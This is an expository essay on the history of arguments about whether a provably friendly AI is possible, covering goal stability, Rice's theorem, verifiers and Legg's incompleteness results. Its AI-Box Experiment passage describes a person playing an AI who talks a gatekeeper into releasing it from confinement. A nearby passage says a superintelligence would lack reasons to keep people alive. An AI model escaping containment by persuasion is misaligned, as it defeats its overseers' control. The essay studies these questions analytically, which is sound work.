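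His reply has limits. It applies to bad goals as well as good ones, since a person who enjoyed murder would refuse a pill that cured him. It also covers only changes that the AI makes knowingly, like the choice to take a single pill whose effect is known. A machine that learns is changing all the time, and its goals might shift without its ever deciding to change them, which is close to what Goertzel had feared in 2004. Yudkowsky also admitted that dividing a mind into abilities and motives is a human habit, useful but not necessarily true to how every mind works. If an AI had no separate part that held its goals, it would be harder to say what refusing the pill would mean.

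### Mistakes in rewriting

An AI that wants to keep its goals might still damage them by accident, and Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. Even a small risk becomes serious over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, and the mistakes are independent of one another, then the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

Yudkowsky looked to chip designers for a solution. When a chip has 155 million transistors and its makers can't repair it after selling it, they may want a formal proof that the design is correct. People overlook errors in long proofs, and theorem-proving programs fail to find them because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. So an engineer chooses the next intermediate result, and a program fills in the formal steps that lead to it. A much simpler program then checks every step, which makes a proof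 of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten.

An advanced AI might invent large designs as people do and check them as a machine does. Yudkowsky thought it might so "remain knowably stable in its goals" through many rewrites. He didn't develop the idea, though he pointed to related work from 2003 by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The chip designers also have an advantage because they can say exactly what multiplication is, whereas Yudkowsky did not say what statement about its own goals the AI would have to prove.

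### A claim about every mind

Yudkowsky then turned to the claim itself. He called it "an enormously strong statement" to say that something can't be done, and gave the examples of building a heavier-than-air flying machine, getting useful energy from nuclear reactions and flying to the Moon. Such a statement covers every approach that people have thought of or ever will think of, so a single success is enough to disprove it.

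In his view, anyone who says friendly AI is theoretically impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design and every ...", which means making a claim about all of them. He added that these include human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer."

In this argument, people who call Friendly AI impossible are making a claim about every mind, while the designer of a Friendly AI makes no promise about minds in general. Yudkowsky described the designer's task as choosing "some particular powerful optimization process whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted", and he warned readers against looking for reasons why optimisation processes of every kind would be friendly. Many biologists before the 1960s had wrongly expected natural selection to have all sorts of good effects, and had invented elaborate reasons why it would.

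The chapter conflates the claim that "no approach will ever work" with the claim that "no friendly mind is possible". If no friendly mind is possible, then no method will produce one. But a friendly mind could be possible even if every method people ever tried failed to produce it. Aeroplanes and Moon landings disproved both kinds of claim, because they showed that flight and Moon travel were possible and that people could find a way to achieve them. Kind human beings were not engineered, so they are evidence only about which minds are possible.

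Yudkowsky conceded the point about methods, writing that there were "any number of vaguely plausible reasons" why Friendly AI might be humanly impossible. He thought it even more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time. Neither outcome would contradict his argument about minds.

Some universal claims can still be proved, and Yudkowsky himself gave an example in *On Doing the Impossible*. Because people understand gears, they can prove that no collection of gears obeying known physics will form a perpetual motion machine. They don't have to test every collection, because conservation of energy rules them all out.

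The claim that Friendly AI is impossible could be true even though it covers every mind, but it needs a reason that also applies to every mind, as conservation of energy applies to every set of gears. The objectors had offered self-modification as that reason. Yudkowsky's remark about quantifiers explains why the reason had to be so general, and the murder pill example shows why self-modification doesn't meet that requirement, though another reason still might.

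### Kind people as a counterexample

The remark about human beings goes further, because a counterexample would settle the matter. Let F(x) mean that x is friendly, and let S(x) mean that x is far more capable than any human. The objectors might be making either of two claims:

- No mind is friendly: ∀x ¬F(x).
- No mind far more capable than a human is friendly: ∀x (S(x) → ¬F(x)).

The example of one kind person disproves the claim that no mind can be friendly, but it does not disprove the claim that no mind far more capable than a human can be. As Yudkowsky reported it, the objection was about "any sufficiently powerful" AI, so his example answers a broader claim than the one the objectors had made.

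A kind person is also not an AI, so the example bears on machines only if a mind with a different material or origin could be kind in the same way. Yudkowsky's 2001 book had considered copying a human mind into a computer. If a copy of a kind person would be kind too, at least one kind artificial mind is possible. But the same book set the copied and improved human as a standard that an AI ought to beat, which makes sense only if the human might go wrong. So even by Yudkowsky's own account, a kind person might not stay kind after becoming superintelligent.

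Human kindness might depend on people being too weak to survive alone. Even a ruler who cares about nobody has good reason to leave most of his subjects alive, because he needs them to grow his food and keep the lights on. Powerful rulers have killed millions of people, but none could have survived long after killing everyone. A superintelligence that could run its own factories and power stations would not have this reason to keep people alive.

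The way people treat animals is perhaps a closer comparison, because animals have little power over people. Some people refuse to eat meat for the animals' sake, although the animals can't reward or punish them. This is evidence that an intelligent being can care about much weaker ones for their own sake. But most people eat meat, and nobody has had as much power over animals, or over other people, as a superintelligence might have over everyone.

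Kind people show that kind minds exist, but their number gives little idea of how common such minds are among all possible minds, because humans share roughly the same brain design. Yudkowsky's chapter explains why with an example. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and each is present independently in half the population, only one individual in 2^10, or 1,024, will have all ten, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species.

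Later writers disagreed about how much anyone could learn from the human case. In an online discussion of *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, one participant argued that the human learning process leads to niceness fairly consistently, whatever strange reasons evolution had for producing it. Researchers should therefore find out which part of the process is responsible. They would not have to repeat evolution, just as the Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds and did not have to re-evolve them. The discussion also contains the opposite conclusion, that human niceness is "no reason to expect an AGI to be nice". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

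Both could be right. A process can be worth copying even if machines won't follow it on their own, and Yudkowsky had argued for years that AIs need not resemble people. But the comparison with the Wright brothers has a weakness, because they could crash a glider and build another, whereas people might not get a second attempt at a superintelligence.

### The claims that kind people do not answer

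"Friendly AI is impossible" can also mean something other than the existence claim, and Yudkowsky's reply is then much less effective.

Someone who says Friendly AI is impossible might mean the general-test claim, that no procedure can sort all programs into friendly and unfriendly. The existence of one kind person doesn't refute this, just as one harmless laundry robot didn't. Yudkowsky did not want to deny the claim, since he used Rice's theorem elsewhere in the chapter to make a similar point about programs that multiply numbers.

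Someone else might mean that nobody can show a powerful AI to be friendly before running it. The existence of kind people doesn't count against this prior-knowledge claim either. Nobody has ever proved that a person is safe. People come to trust one another after watching how they behave, often for years, and parents can't examine a child before birth to find out whether it will be kind. Humans illustrate well how friendly minds could exist while nobody could identify them in advance. The only part of Yudkowsky's reply that bears on the prior-knowledge claim is the passage about chips, where engineers establish something about a complicated machine before they switch it on.

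The human example also fails to refute the claim about outcomes. If people are the model of a friendly mind, then friendly minds sometimes cause disasters. A kind and careful driver can still hit a child who runs into the road, and a well-meaning doctor can prescribe a drug that turns out to be harmful.

An objector who meant one of these other things could have accepted everything Yudkowsky said about kind people and still objected. The chapter doesn't separate the meanings, and Yudkowsky quoted nobody, so there is no way to tell which one his objectors meant.

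### Counting minds

In 2008 Yudkowsky put a number on the size of the claim. He considered only minds that somebody could specify completely in a trillion bits or less, where a bit is a single choice between 0 and 1. A string of a trillion bits can take

2^1,000,000,000,000

different forms, a number with about 301 billion digits. He wrote that any statement about all these minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while any statement that at least one of them has some property has the same number of chances to be true. He concluded that people should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

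Many of these strings would not describe a mind at all, but the number is so large that this hardly matters. The word "chances" is a bigger problem. Suppose that there are N minds, and that each has an independent probability p of being friendly. The probability that none of them is friendly would be

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If each of 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible minds had an independent one in 10^1,000 chance of being Friendly, the probability that none of them was Friendly would be practically zero.

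But anything true of minds as such is true of all of them at once, so they are not independent in this way. Engineers could also describe about two to the trillionth power arrangements of gears, using a trillion bits for each, and the same reasoning would suggest that one of them is almost certainly a perpetual motion machine. None is, because one law of physics rules them all out. The size of a set makes a universal claim harder to believe only when nobody has a reason that applies to the whole set.

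Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. He thought that for almost any *logically consistent* property a person could imagine, at least one possible mind had it. The two sides disagreed about whether great power and friendliness are consistent. If somebody proved that they weren't, no possible mind could have both, however many possible minds there are. Until then, the number of possible minds is a good reason not to generalise from a few imagined AIs. This applies equally to optimists who expect every sufficiently intelligent mind to discover kindness for itself.

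*Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay on a personal blog, criticises similar reasoning about evolution. Someone who counts all the possible arrangements of an organism's parts may conclude that evolution could never have found one that works. This assumes that working parts are all completely unlike one another, but most things that work are similar to other things that work. Human hands and feet have basically the same bones in a slightly different arrangement, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. If the space of minds is structured this way, one friendly design could lead designers to others, though nobody can tell whether it is from the number of possible minds alone.

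Knowing that a friendly mind is possible is also little help in finding one. Suppose that one design in 2^1,000 is friendly. Among two to the trillionth power designs, an enormous number would then be friendly. But a computer that tested a billion billion random designs every second would need about 10^283 seconds to find one, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Engineers don't search at random, so this calculation doesn't estimate how hard the real problem is. It shows how Yudkowsky could be confident that a friendly mind was possible and still wonder whether people would ever build one.

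### Two meanings of "impossible"

On 6 October 2008, in *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky distinguished two uses of the word "impossible". One is "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms", as with the gears. The other is "I can't see any way to do that." He said he had always meant the second when he called something impossible himself.

He had done so fairly often. Two days later, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he listed some of the things that his younger self had dismissed as impossible, including developing a theory of intelligence as precise as the theories of physics and understanding the nature of morality. He had also told people, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!" Yet by 2008 he was describing his task as producing "a provably correct Friendly AI". That is a far more demanding aim than the one in his 2001 book, which had asked only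 that launching the AI should compare well with the alternatives.

He explained the change by saying that people who don't understand a subject can't think of a way to solve its problems, whether easy or hard. After a year or two of study, the same problem may look much easier. When he began, he thought that AI would take forty years and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Individual problems seemed less frightening as he worked on them, but the total amount of work grew because he kept adding problems he had previously written off.

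A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested public-key encryption as another case of something that once looked impossible. It lets people send a message that an eavesdropper can't decode, even if the eavesdropper knows how the sender encrypted it. Another reader thought that science began when some philosophers gave up on "impossible" problems and worked on ones they had some chance of solving, which eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones as well. If he was right, working directly on a solvable problem can be a poor way to solve it.

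Yudkowsky's main illustration was a game called the AI-Box Experiment. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it isolated inside a computer, and one of them found it hard to imagine any words that could persuade him to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and pay him $10 if he refused to let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded him, and then persuaded a second opponent who had also said he couldn't imagine giving in. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

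The two early games are decent evidence that failing to imagine a way to do something doesn't make it impossible. They are weaker evidence about real machines, since there were only five games in all and the rules forbade the players to reveal what had happened. If anything, they support Kurzweil's view, because a merely human intelligence got past restraints the person in charge had thought secure. They don't address the case Yudkowsky cared about, in which the AI has no wish to do harm and nobody has to hold it back.

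In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky announced "clearly and forthrightly that building a Friendly AI is impossible", meaning that nobody yet knew how to do it. He was telling readers to distrust easy solutions, such as making a trustworthy community out of individually untrustworthy AIs. He rejected the stronger meaning, writing, "It's not truly impossible; I can see that much." He said he didn't know how to guess whether it was humanly impossible, or impossible for him, and he declined to give a probability.

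He was harder on AI researchers who told him that Friendly AI was impossible. He was fairly sure they hadn't seriously tried to solve the problem, and thought five minutes of dutiful effort wouldn't have helped them. Many of them may not have seriously tried, but a person who has hardly thought about a problem can still be right that it has no solution.

The distinction also applies to the word "possible". A person who calls something possible may have an example or a proof, or may only see nothing that rules it out. Yudkowsky could point to kind people as examples of friendly minds. He had no example of a friendly mind much more powerful than a person, and no proof that one could exist, so "I can see that much" meant that he saw no obstacle in principle.

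He held to this view as he became more pessimistic. In 2022 he wrote that people were not on course to solve the problem in practice, in time and on the first critical try, but that he was not making the much stronger claim that it was impossible in principle. Yampolskiy agreed with him that people should study the problem closely before giving up on it, and in 2020 quoted his two definitions and looked for an impossibility of the mathematical kind.

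## 2006: why no test can sort all programs, and why engineers may not need one

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky cited a mathematical result, proved decades earlier, which implies that no procedure can sort all programs into friendly and unfriendly ones. He accepted the result but argued that it doesn't stop anyone from building a friendly AI, because a designer has to understand only one program.

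### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten will stop, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will run for ever. Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. The proof that no such procedure exists goes back to work Turing published in 1937. The name came later, and the logician Martin Davis used it in lectures in 1952.

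Suppose that somebody did have such a procedure, called H. A programmer could use it to write a new program, D, which reads the text of any program P and then follows three instructions:

1. Use H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "yes", loop for ever.
3. If H answers "no", stop.

A program's text is data, so the programmer can give D its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H outputs that D will stop, and stops if H outputs that D will loop for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program.

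H might still be right about many other programs. Simply running a program doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who has waited a year can't tell whether it will stop tomorrow or never.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this limit to almost every question about what programs do. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies to any property that meets two conditions:

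- The property depends only on what a program computes. If two programs give the same results for all inputs, either both have the property or neither does. "Multiplies two numbers" meets this condition, but "is less than 1,000 lines long" doesn't.
- The property is non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others lack it.

Each program p computes a function φ_p, and C is the set of functions with a given property. If C contains some computable functions but not all of them, then no algorithm can decide, for every p, whether φ_p belongs to C.

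Rice proved the limit in a paper about sets of numbers that a program can list. He concluded that no general method can get any information about such a set from the program that lists it. In the next sentence he added that there would of course be "special methods for particular functions", which leaves room for success in individual cases.

### A perfect friendliness test would solve the halting problem

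The same reasoning works for friendliness, and the proof needs only a simple definition. Call an agent friendly if it never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. Suppose that a test T can correctly sort every agent into friendly or unfriendly. For any program M, an engineer can build an agent A that repeats these steps:

1. Simulate one more step of M.
2. If M has not stopped, water the neighbour's garden and return to step 1.
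3. If M has stopped, burn down the neighbour's house.

The agent is kind for as long as M keeps running, so

A is friendly if and only if M never stops.

The engineer can build A without knowing whether M stops, and then apply T to A. If T labels A friendly, M runs for ever, and if T labels A unfriendly, M eventually stops. T would therefore solve the halting problem for every M, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

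M could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians had wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number existed, and in 2006 nobody knew. Applying a perfect friendliness test to a gardening robot would have settled the question.

An inspector could work out what this robot will do on any given day by simulating M up to that day, but could never check every day this way because there is no last day. Requiring an agent to always respond on time therefore doesn't help. Rice proved that his result still holds for programs that always produce an answer, and even for a simpler class in which every loop has a limit fixed before it begins.

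The proof depends on defining friendliness by behaviour. Someone who cares about motives might call the robot unfriendly because it contains instructions for arson, even if it never follows them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputed whether Rice's theorem can settle such questions for machine traits in general. The proof also uses a friendly routine, watering the garden, so it can't show that friendly agents don't exist.

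### Chips and bridges

In the second section of his chapter, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could predict what AIs will do, then admitted that he had deliberately phrased the question to be unanswerable. Citing Rice, he wrote that nobody can predict whether an arbitrary computational system carries out even simple multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, he explained, because they "deliberately use designs that they can understand."

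Engineers who understand a chip's design can sometimes verify it without testing every input. A chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. But engineers can build the chip to do long multiplication in binary, using many copies of a small circuit that adds three single digits. Each digit is 0 or 1, so this circuit has only eight possible inputs. If the engineers check those eight cases and prove that the wiring carries out long multiplication, they have covered every pair. They might have no comparable shortcut if the same parts were wired together at random.

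Civil engineers have the same advantage with the 30-ton bridge, but Yudkowsky warned that they still need theory despite their safety margin. To claim rigorously that the bridge will hold at least 30 tons, they may need much of the same understanding they would need to calculate its exact breaking point.

He contrasted them with alchemists, who had a recipe for turning lead into gold but could not explain why it should do that rather than turn gold into lead. Yudkowsky thought some early researchers had been just as hopeful when they expected layered neural networks to be intelligent. His reply to Rice's theorem therefore helps only people who can explain why their design will be friendly.

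### When checking every case is possible

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a chip with a fixed number of inputs, because in principle somebody could test them all. Suppose that the controller for a water pump reads ten sensors, each either on or off. It has no memory of earlier readings and must choose an action within 1,000 steps. The number of possible readings is

2^10 = 1,024,

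so a complete check takes at most 1,024,000 steps, which an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second. If the controller never chooses a dangerous action in any of these cases, the engineers have proved that it never will, provided that the hardware works as designed.

With 300 sensors there are

2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

possible readings, about twenty billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is still decidable, because a procedure exists that would give the right answer in a finite time, but no computer could ever finish it. Memory causes the same trouble. If the controller with ten sensors also remembers 20 bits from earlier readings, the engineers have 2^30 combinations to check, or about a billion.

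People who answer Rice's theorem by pointing out that real computers are finite often overlook how long a check could take. *design implement and verify*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, correctly claims that the theorem "vanishes" for programs that fit in the universe, but an engineer can't use a check that would take billions of years.

Powell (2009) made a more careful attempt in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, posted to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He described a method from a published paper that runs a program for N + 1 steps, where N is the number of different states the computer and its memory can be in. By then the program has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself for ever. According to the paper, N is normally far too large for this to be practical. Powell disagreed, and suggested dividing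 the program into small functions that each use a few megabytes of memory. He estimated that such a function would have "terabytes or less" of possible states, and thought that a machine mind could reasonably begin by checking all its own code this way.

His estimate appears to rest on a mistake. He calculated the number of memory states by squaring the number of bits, but each extra bit doubles the number of states. One megabyte of memory contains about 8.4 million bits. Squaring that gives about 70 trillion, which is roughly the size Powell had in mind. The correct figure is 2 to the power of 8.4 million, which has about 2.5 million digits. Dividing a program into parts is still good advice, but most parts have too many states to list, so somebody has to reason about how they work, as the chip designers do.

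### Checkers that can answer "unknown"

The friendliness test in the proof had to classify every program correctly. A checker becomes possible if it can also answer "unknown". A *sound* verifier never passes a bad program. It is *incomplete* if it answers "unknown" for some good ones. With V for the verifier and F(p) for "program p is friendly", soundness means that

V(p) = "pass" implies F(p).

A verifier that returns "unknown" for every program is sound but useless. To be useful, it must pass enough of the programs people want to run.

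Computer scientists have built such tools for the halting problem itself. Take a program that holds two whole numbers, x and y. While both are above zero, the program keeps asking its user to choose between two moves. One move takes 1 from x and adds 1 to y, and the other takes 1 from y. Since y can go up as well as down, it may not be obvious that the program ever stops. But the quantity

2x + y

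falls by exactly 1 whichever move the user chooses. If x starts at 3 and y at 4, the quantity starts at 10 and can't fall below zero, so the program stops within ten moves. A tool that finds this quantity has proved that the program stops without trying every sequence of choices. If it finds nothing suitable, it answers "unknown", although the program may still stop. Tools of this sort have proved that some Windows device drivers, the programs that let a computer use its hardware, always finish their tasks.

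Any sound verifier for friendliness that always gives an answer must miss infinitely many friendly programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of those programs to the verifier would produce a test that sorts every program correctly, which Rice's theorem rules out.

A designer may not need a test that sorts all programs. If 400 of 1,000 designs are friendly and a sound verifier passes only 30, it has failed to recognise 370 friendly designs, but all 30 that passed are friendly, and the designer needs only one. Programmers can also improve their chances of passing by using simpler languages that are easier to check, or by supplying a proof with the program.

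But the verifier needs a precise statement of what to check, and in 2006 nobody had one for "acting for the good of humanity". The verifier could guarantee only that a program met whatever definition the verifier's makers chose. If they defined friendliness as never touching anyone, it could correctly pass a robot that lets a child drown.

### A design that is both understood and powerful

Yudkowsky's reply depends on finding a design that people understand well enough to check and that is powerful enough to be the AI they wanted. Rice's theorem doesn't show whether such a design exists. It rules out a method that can check every program, but the programs people can check might include very powerful ones, or only simple ones such as pump controllers and multiplication circuits.

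*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies to a later theorem based on Rice's. It points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. This shows that a general limit still allows individual successes, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has a comparable proof about a powerful AI.

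The multiplication chip is also an unusually easy case. Its designers know the right answer for any pair of numbers, while people would want a very capable AI largely because it could find answers they don't know. An AI's designers might still foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps, as with Deep Blue. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport by turns he couldn't predict. But his confidence that they would arrive came from long experience of people and their aims. To be similarly confident, the designers of a new kind of machine would need some other reason to believe it was aiming at the right thing.

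A capable AI might also run programs that its designers had never seen. *design implement and verify* describes a program that adds two numbers correctly only if some other program never stops. The post dismisses the danger, arguing that nobody writes software like that. Nobody would write an adder that way, but web browsers already run programs that their makers have never inspected, and an AI that could write software would create new ones constantly. Its designers could forbid it to run anything that a sound verifier hadn't passed, but it would then lose every useful program for which the verifier returned "unknown". The reply is even harder to apply to the large trained networks of later years, which nobody designed in detail.

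Springer reprinted Yudkowsky's discussion in 2012 as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a critical commentary by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen (2012) found little to fault in the advice to choose the right target and a design that would reach it, though he compared it to telling an investor to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but of no practical help. He complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although researchers had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems.

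Allen also thought that Yudkowsky had given a shallow account of engineering. Engineers rarely choose freely among all possible designs. They adapt an inherited design, then test and refine it, a process that Allen called "far from guaranteeing optimization." He was writing about finding the best design, and a bridge can be safe without being the best possible one. But his description weakens Yudkowsky's reply, because people who build an AI by adapting older systems may never understand the whole design. Allen argued that the risks would depend on how the AI was developed, and might be different for an AI developed from self-driving cars than for one developed from military robots.

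Testing and proof can also work together. Chip designers test and refine a circuit for months, and may then prove that the finished version multiplies correctly. Without the proof, they know only about the cases they tried. The gardening robot would pass every test that ended before M stopped. Allen's account is probably closer to how most engineers work, but it gives less reason to trust a machine in untested circumstances.

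### From "not every program" to "no program"

Popular accounts often make Rice's theorem sound stronger than it is. In a 2019 post on Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence, Yampolskiy wrote that no effective method can "decide if a program will exhibit" a particular non-trivial behaviour. This is correct if "a program" means "any program whatever", as a mathematician will read it, but another reader could easily think that nobody can decide the question for even one program, which is false.

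Let R(T, p) mean that test T gives the right answer about program p. Rice's theorem shows that every test fails on some program:

∀T ∃p ¬R(T, p).

It does not show that some program defeats every test:

∃p ∀T ¬R(T, p).

The second statement is false. If one test labels every program "friendly" and another labels every program "unfriendly", one of them is right about any particular program. People still need evidence or a proof about that program to work out which one.

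Mind Matters' *“Friendly” Artificial Intelligence Would Kill Us*, an essay by the computer engineer Eric Holloway, moves from "not every program" to "no program" without mentioning Rice. Holloway imagined a robot called Alf that can output either 0 or 1. Engineers simulate Alf's circuits, predict what it will do and tell it the prediction. If Alf can make decisions, he argued, it can do the opposite, so the prediction must be both right and wrong. He wrote a short program to illustrate this:

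- If the input is 0, output 1.
- If the input is 1, output 0.

He concluded that nothing can be both completely predictable and able to make decisions. A friendly AI would have to be predictable so that people could be sure it would never do wrong, and it would have to make decisions so that it wasn't stupid. He therefore called friendly AI logically impossible.

Alf's program is completely predictable, because anyone who knows the input knows the output. An engineer who hides the prediction from Alf will be right every time. The engineer can't give Alf a correct prediction as its input, because Alf reverses whatever it receives. The program D in the halting proof uses the same trick, but there it shows only that no predictor is right about every program.

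Holloway then argued that if people can't tell such a short program what it will do next, they certainly can't tell a far more complex one. But the difficulty comes from Alf's rule of contradicting its input, which a more complex program needn't have. Suppose that a program receives two numbers and a prediction of its output, and always returns the larger of the two numbers. If an engineer gives it 4 and 9 and tells it that it will return 9, it returns 9. It has chosen between alternatives, and the engineer correctly told it what it would choose. Holloway might reply that a real decision-maker must be able to do the opposite of what was predicted, but a program with that ability won't necessarily use it.

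People also don't need to predict everything an AI will do to know that it won't do harm. Suppose Alf makes tea when it outputs 0 and coffee when it outputs 1. Nobody can correctly tell Alf which drink it is about to make, but its program has only two possible outputs, and both are harmless.

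## 2006 to 2010: arguments from incompleteness and from the complexity of the world

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is friendly, so anyone who wanted to show that no AI could be provably friendly needed another argument. Shane Legg, then a doctoral student at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, looked for one in September 2006. He published "Friendly AI is bunk" on his website on 9 September and "Unprovability of friendly AI" six days later. Goertzel and Pitt cite both posts in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) for the point that defining friendliness formally is harder than it might seem.

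The later post's title is close to the prior-knowledge claim, that nobody can show a powerful AI to be friendly before running it. Legg thought he had the outline of a proof, but it did not hold up. That year he also published a peer-reviewed theorem about the limits of proof, which people have since used to argue against provable friendliness.

### Predicting the next digit

The theorem is about prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of predicting data, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a later form of this method covers essentially any conceivable natural environment. But no computer can carry it out, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computable approximation matches it in the long run. In *Is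 there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a method that computers could run might be nearly as simple and general.

Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the limits he found don't come from a shortage of any of these.

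He measured complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record is likely to produce it.

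A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with zeros for ever. But every predictor also fails completely on some sequence. Suppose that a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw. A program can defeat it by working out each guess and outputting the opposite:

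1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The predictor gets every digit wrong, although a child could continue the sequence. The same trick works against any predictor. The program that generates the contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so

K(contrary sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c,

where c is a fixed number of bits. Making the predictor guess partly at random doesn't help much. The program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

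### Powerful predictors have to be complex

No predictor can learn every sequence, so Legg instead considered predictors of power n, which learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. Legg proved that such a predictor exists for every n.

Some programs of at most n bits eventually stop producing digits, while others go on for ever. Let h be the number that go on for ever. The predictor has this number built in. After seeing k digits, it takes three steps:

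1. Run all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 digits.
2. Discard any whose first k digits differ from the ones observed.
3. Output the next digit from whichever remaining program comes first in a fixed order.

Early on, a program that is about to stop may cause a wrong guess. Eventually only the h endless programs get far enough to count, and the observed digits rule out all the wrong sequences, so every guess from then on is correct. If n is 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed size.

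No predictor with this power can be much simpler. Suppose that one had power 1,000 but a complexity of only 300 bits. Its contrary sequence would have a complexity of little more than 300 bits, so the predictor ought to learn it, yet the predictor gets every digit of it wrong. In general, a predictor with power n must satisfy

K(predictor) > n − c.

Legg concluded that computers cannot run any prediction method that is both simple and highly general. He expected highly complex methods to be very difficult to analyse, so that beyond some point their development "must become mainly an experimental endeavour".

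But something with high Kolmogorov complexity can still be easy to understand. A person can follow the three steps above without difficulty. Nearly all the predictor's complexity is in the number h. People know exactly what h means but have no general method for calculating it.

### Why nobody can prove that they are powerful

Legg's last theorem uses the idea behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. The system is *consistent* if no statement can be both proved and disproved. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that in every consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Gregory Chaitin later found a version based on the length of programs, and Legg adapted its structure.

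Suppose a formal system contained a proof that some particular predictor has power 1,000. A search program could go through every possible proof in order, stop at the first one showing that a predictor has this power, and output that predictor. The program needs only the rules of the formal system, some instructions and the number 1,000. If the number takes about 18 bits and everything else takes 500, the program is a description of the predictor only about 518 bits long. But a predictor with power 1,000 must have a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, so the proof can't exist.

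The argument does not work for a predictor with power 100, because 518 bits is more than 100. It works only above a threshold that depends on the formal system and the programming language. Legg estimated this threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of the two. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the size of a twenty-word sentence in a text file.

For every suitable formal system F there is therefore a threshold m such that, for every n > m and every predictor p with power n,

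F does not prove "p has power n".

Rice's theorem allows proofs about individual programs, but Legg's theorem rules out such proofs for every predictor above the threshold. A mathematician could get around this limit by adding "p has power n" to the system as a new axiom, but would need some other reason to believe the axiom.

Nobody can prove that a version of Legg's own predictor with power 1,000,000 has that power, because nobody can prove that its value of h is correct. But his reasoning does prove that the predictor has that power *if* the value is correct.

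### From prediction to friendliness

Legg extended his results to reinforcement learners, agents that choose actions to receive as much reward as possible. Such an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. Legg therefore concluded that very powerful agents must be complex, and that people can't discover extremely powerful ones by mathematics.

The paper isn't about friendliness. One later reader reconstructed the argument from it roughly as follows: a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, and incompleteness makes that impossible. Write P for "the AI is powerful" and S for "the AI is safe". A formal system that proves "P and S" must also prove P, so if it can't prove P, it can't prove both together. But it might still prove

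P → S,

meaning "if the AI is powerful, then it is safe", and it might even prove S on its own.

Suppose a chess program gets a move from a separate engine. If the move is legal, the program plays it, and otherwise it plays the first legal move on a list. A programmer who knows nothing about the engine can still prove that the program never makes an illegal move. The proof holds whether the engine is the strongest player in the world or picks moves at random. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a similar proof about a powerful AI. Such a proof is difficult because nobody has defined a friendly action as exactly as the rules of chess define a legal move.

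An "if powerful, then safe" proof also doesn't cover the case where the AI turns out not to be powerful. Engineers might prove that a driverless car will never hit a pedestrian if it recognises every pedestrian in time, but that proof doesn't protect the people it fails to recognise. The engineers also need evidence that the car recognises pedestrians well enough, or a second proof that it drives safely when it doesn't. They can get some of the evidence from tests, since Legg's theorem limits only what they can prove.

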